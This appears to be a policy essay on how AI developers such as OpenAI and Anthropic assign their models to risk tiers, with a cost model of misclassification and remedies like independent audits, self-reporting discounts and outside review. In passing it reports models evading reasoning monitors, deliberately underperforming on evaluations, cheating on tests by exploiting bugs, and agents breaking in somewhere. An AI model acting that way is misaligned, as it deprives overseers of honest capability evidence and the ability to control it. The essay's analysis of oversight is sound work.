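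OpenAI also decided for itself which safeguards were enough. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the rating, and released Astra four weeks after it first suspected that the rating applied. The safeguards rely partly on monitoring the model's written reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, however, Astra could sometimes evade this monitoring when told to commit certain kinds of sabotage. A stricter judge might have required more before release, which would have made the classification more burdensome for the company.

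Even so, the cost model would not easily have predicted the announcement of 7 August. The evidence was a few days old and inconclusive, and pausing work on the company's best model was costly. OpenAI could have kept testing for another month without telling anyone. The incident made a low rating more dangerous because outsiders were paying more attention to what OpenAI's models could do. That may explain part of the decision, but not fully why OpenAI acted so quickly.

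### Who checks the self-improvement ratings?

Critics of the GPT-5.5 system card objected that no outside organisation had tested the model for AI self-improvement, although outsiders had tested its biology and cybersecurity abilities.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced its tests of self-improvement. One had become too easy, and another contained problems that models couldn't solve under the test conditions. The new set has five parts:

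1. Models look for bugs in OpenAI's own past experiments.
2. They write fast code for the company's chips.
3. They speed up the training of a small language model.
4. They have five hours to improve an existing model.
5. They compete on data science problems.

A company could keep a model in the lower risk class indefinitely by replacing every test the model passes. But OpenAI also retired hacking tests that had become too easy, and then gave Astra a higher cybersecurity rating.

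OpenAI also brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR tried to measure how long a software task Sol could complete by itself, but the model cheated so often, for example by exploiting bugs in the test, that METR didn't consider the result robust. Using other test results and incident reports from OpenAI, METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. But full automation is close to OpenAI's definition of Critical. A model far from replacing the research staff can still reach High by helping each of them as much as a good engineer would, so METR's judgment doesn't show whether Sol was below High.

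OpenAI also assessed Astra as below High. It solved 32 of the 41 debugging problems (78%), which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI reports that this was below its indicative threshold. It gives numerical thresholds for biology but not in its discussion of the debugging test, so readers can't judge how close Astra came. Axios reports that OpenAI had, for the first time, given other models a significant role in supervising a model's training. None of the five tests directly covers this kind of help, although OpenAI's use of it doesn't prove that the rating was too low.

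The criticism applied again to Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested it in biology and Irregular tested it in cybersecurity, but OpenAI names no outside evaluator in its account of the self-improvement tests. An outside check would have been especially useful there because OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without its monitors noticing, at least when the company pushed it to evade them. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra did this in the debugging test, but a low score is weaker evidence for the lower risk class if a model can hide what it can do.

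Eleven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the tests for this threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents both models as available products, so the High rating didn't prevent Astra's release.

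The additional safeguards probably required little extra work, because both models were already classified as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. The lack of outside evaluators also matters less when a developer has placed its model in the higher class. It will matter more when OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical in self-improvement, because a Critical classification can halt development.

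### The predictions against the record

The table compares the decisions by whether the developer already had the safeguards for the higher class and by how clear the evidence was. These two factors should matter most in the cost model.

| Decision | Safeguards for the higher class | Evidence | Class chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | Ready by the release | Inconclusive | Higher |
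| GPT-5.3-Codex, hacking | Mostly ready | Inconclusive | Higher |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, long-range autonomy | Not ready | Inconclusive, no robust tests | Lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | Mostly in place | Hard to rule out | Lower |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, self-improvement | Probably mostly in place | Below High on OpenAI's own tests | Lower |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in hacking | Not ready when OpenAI first suspected it | Inconclusive at first, then strong | Higher |
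| GPT-6.2 Astra, self-improvement | Probably mostly in place | Above High in OpenAI's judgment | Higher |

The first prediction, that developers classify high when safeguards are ready and cheap, fits Opus 4, GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's biology rating for Astra. Astra scored 63% on one test of laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold, but it had refused many questions. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI treats the model as High partly because of such results, and has had the safeguards for that class since 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 does not fit the prediction.

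Readiness may not be the cause of the higher classification, however. A developer that expects its next model to be dangerous will build safeguards and then put the model in the higher class, so an honest forecast may explain both the safeguards and the classification. A strict test is impossible because none of the companies has published what its safeguards cost.

The evidence is weaker for the prediction that developers choose the lower class when the higher one would bring delay and the tests leave room for judgment. The best example in its favour is the classification of GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. Astra is a clear example against it, because OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release when it couldn't yet tell whether the model was Critical. One delay doesn't refute the prediction, particularly so soon after an incident, but a second in calmer circumstances would seriously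 weaken it.

OpenAI would probably have given Astra the same biology rating even if the higher class, Critical, had brought no extra burden, because Astra fell well short of several test thresholds. On one test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI may still have had a reason to avoid the Critical class, since it was still working out safeguards for it. It also set the thresholds itself, after consulting 14 outside experts on three of the four tests, and calls them preliminary.

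Developers changed thresholds or required safeguards when a high class was close, as the third prediction says. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it, and raised its threshold for AI research later in the same month as the decision on Opus 4.6. In the document where it first classed a model as High for hacking, OpenAI explained that its safeguards for High models also depended on autonomy. All three changes or clarifications reduced what the companies had to do. After the Hugging Face incident, though, just as a model was reaching the highest class, OpenAI introduced stricter monitoring and security requirements and said that its approach had to extend beyond the existing framework. The prediction is therefore right about some of the timing but not always about the direction.

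The fourth prediction is that outside tests and incidents push classifications up. OpenAI did rate Astra Critical soon after the incident, but Astra was also far better at hacking than GPT-5.6, so we can't compare similar models from before and after the incident. Outside testing doesn't seem to have raised any of these ratings. Irregular's findings on GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra were less alarming than OpenAI's own conclusions, and METR's judgment of GPT-5.6 agreed with the lower classification.

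### Ability, advertising or caution?

The simplest rival explanation is that the models had the abilities their developers reported. This fits Astra's cybersecurity results well. An attack on a browser either works or it doesn't, and OpenAI was reporting the flaws to the companies that could fix them, so it couldn't easily have invented the results. It also explains why ratings generally rose as models improved. The explanation fits Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex less well, because their developers said they didn't know whether the models had crossed the threshold.

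Another possibility is that high ratings attract customers. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the model's cybersecurity skills and its 100% score on ExploitBench, which OpenAI elsewhere warns may be inflated. But a company can advertise a score without accepting the risk class that comes with it. The Critical class made the product less useful to ordinary buyers, who met more refusals and interruptions. It may have helped OpenAI attract security teams to its trusted programme, but a company interested only in sales would probably have preferred to advertise the score without the restrictions.

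Sincere caution fits the decisions on Opus 4 and Astra, where the developers took on work before they knew it was necessary. It fits the decision on GPT-5.3-Codex less well, since an equally cautious company would have assumed that the model might have long-range autonomy and waited until it had the safeguards. OpenAI may have become more cautious between February and August, and a break-in by its own agents would be a good reason.

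Caution and fear of sanctions are hard to separate because both lead developers to choose a higher class. Public attention was unusually high when OpenAI made its first announcement about Astra, so a cautious company and one afraid of sanctions might have acted the same way. A clearer test would be a decision in which the evidence is inconclusive, the higher class would delay an important release, and no recent incident has drawn attention to the developer. None of the decisions in the table meets all three conditions.

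## Measures that change the incentive to misclassify

An authority that wants companies to classify more accurately can keep the same classes and change companies' incentives for choosing among them. In the simplest version of the cost model, a company's classification cut-off is the tier cost divided by the expected sanction, or C/(dF).

| Measure | What it changes | Effect on the cut-off | Price |
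|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Raise the chance of discovery, d | Lower | Auditors' fees; more over-classification if fines stay the same |
| Smaller sanctions for self-reporting | Make it cheaper to admit a wrong class | Little change if the discount is small, higher if it is large | Smaller fines; weaker deterrence if too generous |
| Advance rulings | Replace the company's guess, q, with an answer | None | Officials' time, and delay |
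| Public registers | Raise d for companies that register | Lower | A reason to stay off the register |
| Smaller steps between tiers | Lower the tier cost, C, of the next step up | Lower for that step | More boundaries to argue about |
| Penalties for needlessly high classes | Add a cost to choosing the higher class | Higher | More under-classification |

### Auditors who don't depend on the company

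An audit makes discovery more likely only if the auditor reports honestly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement over two years. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups and left one group under the old system. For the other, they made four changes together with the state regulator:

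- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so a factory couldn't reward a lenient auditor or drop a strict one.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did. Many of the false readings lay just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than their skill or character. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction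 came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

This is strong evidence, because chance decided which factories got the new system. But the researchers introduced the main changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed, and an authority that copied only the random assignment might not get the same results. The method also depends on being able to check the first measurement with a second. An engineer can take another reading from the same chimney, but two experts may honestly disagree about whether an app "provides information" for a diagnosis.

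More inspections don't always help as much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a related experiment in which the same four economists doubled the inspection rate for some factories in Gujarat and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits the regulator's inspectors chose. Random inspection is a good way to measure how common misclassification is, but an authority that already knows where to look may deter more of it by following its suspicions.

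Better detection can also lead a company that under-classifies to over-classify instead. In the worked example with a €15 million fine, this happens when audits double the chance of discovery from 5% to 10%, because the company's cut-off moves from above society's to below it. The authority can avoid this by reducing the fine to €10 million at the same time.

### A smaller sanction for companies that report themselves

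A company may discover only after a sale that it chose too low a risk class. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, argue that the law should then let it report the error in return for a sanction slightly below what it would expect to pay if it kept quiet. The company reports because that is cheaper. Deterrence hardly changes, because breaking the rule costs almost as much as before, and the authority doesn't have to look for companies that have reported.

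Suppose 400 of 2,000 exporters have each made one shipment under too low a class. The authority inspects 10% of exporters at €5,000 each, and a company it catches pays €1 million. Staying silent costs a guilty company €100,000 on average. If the authority charges companies that report themselves €95,000, all 400 have a reason to report. It then needs to inspect only 160 of the remaining 1,600 exporters instead of 200 of the 2,000, which saves €200,000. It also learns of 400 wrong classes instead of about 40.

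The authority can't use the reports as a reason to inspect less. If it reduced the inspection rate to 5%, staying silent would cost a company €50,000 on average, and no company would pay €95,000 to report itself.

Self-reporting works less well for a product that is still on sale, because a company that reports must also start paying for the higher class. If that costs €30,000, the expected cost of staying silent is 10% of €1,030,000, or €103,000, so reporting is cheaper only if the sanction for it is below €73,000. If the higher class costs €400,000, the expected cost of staying silent is €140,000, and the company won't report even if the authority waives the sanction. We should therefore expect more reports about past shipments than about software that would need expensive certification.

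A discount for self-reporting can also be too generous. If companies could always report their own misclassification and pay only €20,000, some would deliberately choose the lower class, sell for a year and then confess. Authorities can limit this by refusing the discount to companies that knowingly misclassified, but knowledge is difficult to prove.

### How US export authorities treat disclosures

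BIS, the US export control agency, gives companies credit for voluntarily disclosing a violation before the government learns of it from someone else. Under penalty guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024, the starting penalty for a less serious violation is at most the value of the transaction, or at most half that value if the exporter disclosed the violation. In egregious cases, disclosure halves the maximum starting penalty. The State Department also treats disclosure as a reason for leniency in violations involving military exports.

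A 50% discount alone is too small for Kaplow and Shavell's argument to hold. If a $1 million sale has a 10% chance of discovery, staying silent costs the exporter at most $100,000 on average, while disclosing it could cost $500,000. By that comparison, disclosure is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 50%.

In practice BIS closes most disclosures with a warning letter or no action. If one disclosure in 20 led to the full $500,000, the average cost would be $25,000, and disclosing would cost less on average than staying silent at any chance of discovery above 2.5%. How BIS uses its discretion therefore matters more than the discount in its guidelines. Exporters have to trust that BIS will remain lenient, and the higher penalties of the past two years may have weakened that trust.

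In April 2023, BIS also announced that it would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor when setting penalties, and the 2024 guidelines include this rule. Officials later reported receiving more disclosures of serious violations. The policy may have caused the increase, but new restrictions on trade with Russia had also added many rules that exporters could break. I know of no comparison group that would separate the two effects.

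Better evidence comes from US environmental law, which has a similar programme. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations after a recent inspection or enforcement action. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance. The programme may not have caused that improvement, because the companies that disclosed may have been the ones already trying to improve. Still, both results suggest that lenient treatment needs to be backed by active inspection.

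### Advance rulings mostly help cautious companies

A company can learn which class is correct by getting an official ruling before sale. If rulings are free and quick, they are especially valuable to companies that would otherwise over-classify. Take a company with the tier cost of €400,000, a 10% chance of discovery and q = 0.3. Without a ruling, it chooses the higher class and pays €400,000. With a ruling, it pays only if the higher class is correct, so its expected cost falls to €120,000.

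If the chance of discovery is 1%, the same company would rather not ask for an advance ruling, for the same reason it would rather not test its product. Advance rulings can therefore considerably reduce over-classification but have almost no effect on deliberate under-classification.

Making a ruling binding on the company that requests it helps only partly. Since 2016, an EU ruling on a product's customs code has bound the company that asked for it as well as the customs authorities. A company can no longer ignore a ruling it dislikes, but a company that expects an unfavourable ruling has another reason not to ask for one. An authority could instead publish anonymised rulings, so that companies that never ask also learn where the boundary is and find it harder to claim an honest mistake.

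### Who appears on a public register

A register lets rivals, journalists and researchers compare the classes of similar products, which makes misclassification more likely to be discovered at little cost to the authority. But under the AI Act, as with New York's hiring law, a company that decides the rules don't cover its product at all doesn't appear. Greater scrutiny of registered exemptions could lead companies to keep the most doubtful ones off the register.

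An authority can reduce that problem by asking every company for an answer. New York City, for instance, could require every large employer to state each year whether it uses software to rank applicants. An employer that uses such software but now says nothing would have to admit it or make a false statement, which investigators could compare with its contracts. But thousands of employers that use no such software would also have to fill in a form, and some may commission unnecessary audits because they aren't sure how to answer.

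### Smaller steps between tiers

A company has a strong reason to choose a lower risk class when the next class up brings one large increase in cost. Suppose complying with the higher class costs €400,000 and prevents €1 million of harm if the product belongs there. The expected sanction for wrongly choosing the lower class is €750,000. The authority then adds a middle class that costs €100,000 and prevents €300,000 of the harm. The expected sanction for choosing it when the product belongs in the top class is €300,000.

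A company with q = 0.4 used to choose the lowest class, which cost it €300,000 on average. It now chooses the middle class, which costs it €220,000 on average (€100,000 plus 40% of €300,000), and society gains €20,000. However, a company with q = 0.6 used to choose the top class for €400,000 and now also prefers the middle one, at €280,000. Society's expected net benefit from that product falls from €200,000 to €80,000. A middle class therefore attracts companies from the top class as well as the lowest. It does more good if it includes the cheapest effective safeguards, and less if it is mostly paperwork.

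### Penalties for needlessly high classes

Authorities could also penalise over-classification. Let e be the chance that an authority finds a needlessly high class, and P the penalty. A company that chooses the higher class then expects to pay eP if the lower one is correct, and its cut-off becomes

(C + eP) / (dF + eP).

For a company with a 10% chance of discovery and a €15 million fine for under-classification, an expected penalty of about €333,000 for over-classification would raise the cut-off from 0.27 to society's 0.40. But the same penalty would raise the cut-off from 0.53 to 0.68 for a company with a 5% chance of discovery, which was already not cautious enough. The authority would also need inspectors to look for products that are safer than their makers declared. Reducing the fine for under-classification has the same effect on the first company and costs nothing to enforce.

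A fee for each use of the higher class, like the one Takáts proposes for bank reports, is simpler than a penalty for over-classifying because nobody has to prove that the class was wrong. It makes most sense where unnecessary entries waste an authority's attention. In AI development, a penalty could do serious harm by encouraging developers to wait for proof of danger before adding safeguards. Anthropic, for example, put Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards without knowing whether the model needed them.

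### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has begun to let outsiders check its judgments, which makes a wrongly low classification more likely to be discovered. In 2025, the nonprofit METR reviewed a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. It saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review (METR, 2025).

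The October 2026 review was more limited. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but removed nothing. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

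The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to say that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, the low rating could become wrong as soon as the models improve, and Anthropic might not notice.

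Anthropic had already raised its own risk rating from "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations but maintained that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. This fits the prediction that incidents push classifications up, although the change was to a general risk rating and not a capability threshold.

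METR had much more access for a second review, which covered automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it "plausible" that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a plausible crossing could have been enough to put a model in the higher class, but under the current policy it isn't. METR and Anthropic could therefore agree on all the facts and still put the same model in different classes.

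Outside readers can also catch ordinary mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and noticed a miscounted survey answer.

Anthropic must brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly. The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers Anthropic selects need the trust's approval. This is a small step towards the Gujarat system, since Anthropic no longer has sole control over who checks it. But Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, and its CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. An unfavourable review would matter mainly if the trust used its influence over the board.

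### Should independent bodies make the threshold decisions?

Some critics want to go further and have an independent body decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which would end self-classification for the most important models. One version of the proposal would also replace OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement with a numerical limit. Development would stop once an outside body found that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference.

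A number would leave less room for argument, but someone has to be able to measure it reliably, and METR couldn't for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside groups could usefully audit developers, but that the science lags behind the discussion of auditing. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Repeating an auditor's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would reveal carelessness or dishonesty, but not that everyone was using a bad test.

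Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six people can examine a few important decisions closely, but they can't follow everything the company does. Assigning evaluators at random would be difficult with so few available, particularly if some had to recuse themselves because they had worked for a developer.

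Delay may cost a developer more than the evaluators do. If an independent team costs $10 million a year and takes 30 days to decide on a model that earns $1 million a day, the delay costs the developer $30 million per model. The team could avoid much of this delay by working inside the company during training, but that would give more outsiders access to the company's secrets and make the evaluators more dependent on its goodwill.

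Secrecy also limits what everyone else can learn. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. METR could describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers still have to take its reasoning largely on trust, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government regulator bound by confidentiality could see the same material without giving the company control over its report, but the public would learn no more.

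Gyges's most serious objection is that METR isn't independent. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It doesn't accept money from AI developers for its work, but it does accept free use of their models, which is worth a lot. Gyges also traces part of its funding, through another organisation, to a donor whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in or depend on a company they evaluate.

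METR published criticism saying that Anthropic's models may have crossed a threshold, which suggests that it doesn't only tell the company what it wants to hear. But in both its October and November reviews, METR also agreed that the overall risk was low, so neither review tested what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop. Payment from a central fund and a legal right of access would protect METR, or any other evaluator, in that situation.

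Such a body could make the opposite mistake. People would blame it for declaring a dangerous model safe, but few would notice the benefits lost when it held back a harmless one. It might therefore set its cut-off for calling a model dangerous too low, even if it had no ties to any developer. A legislator could set a deadline for each decision and let the developer appeal, but a short deadline would favour whoever benefits from incomplete evidence. Developers would have a reason to supply evidence slowly if the model could go ahead unless the body objected in time, and quickly if it needed the body's approval.
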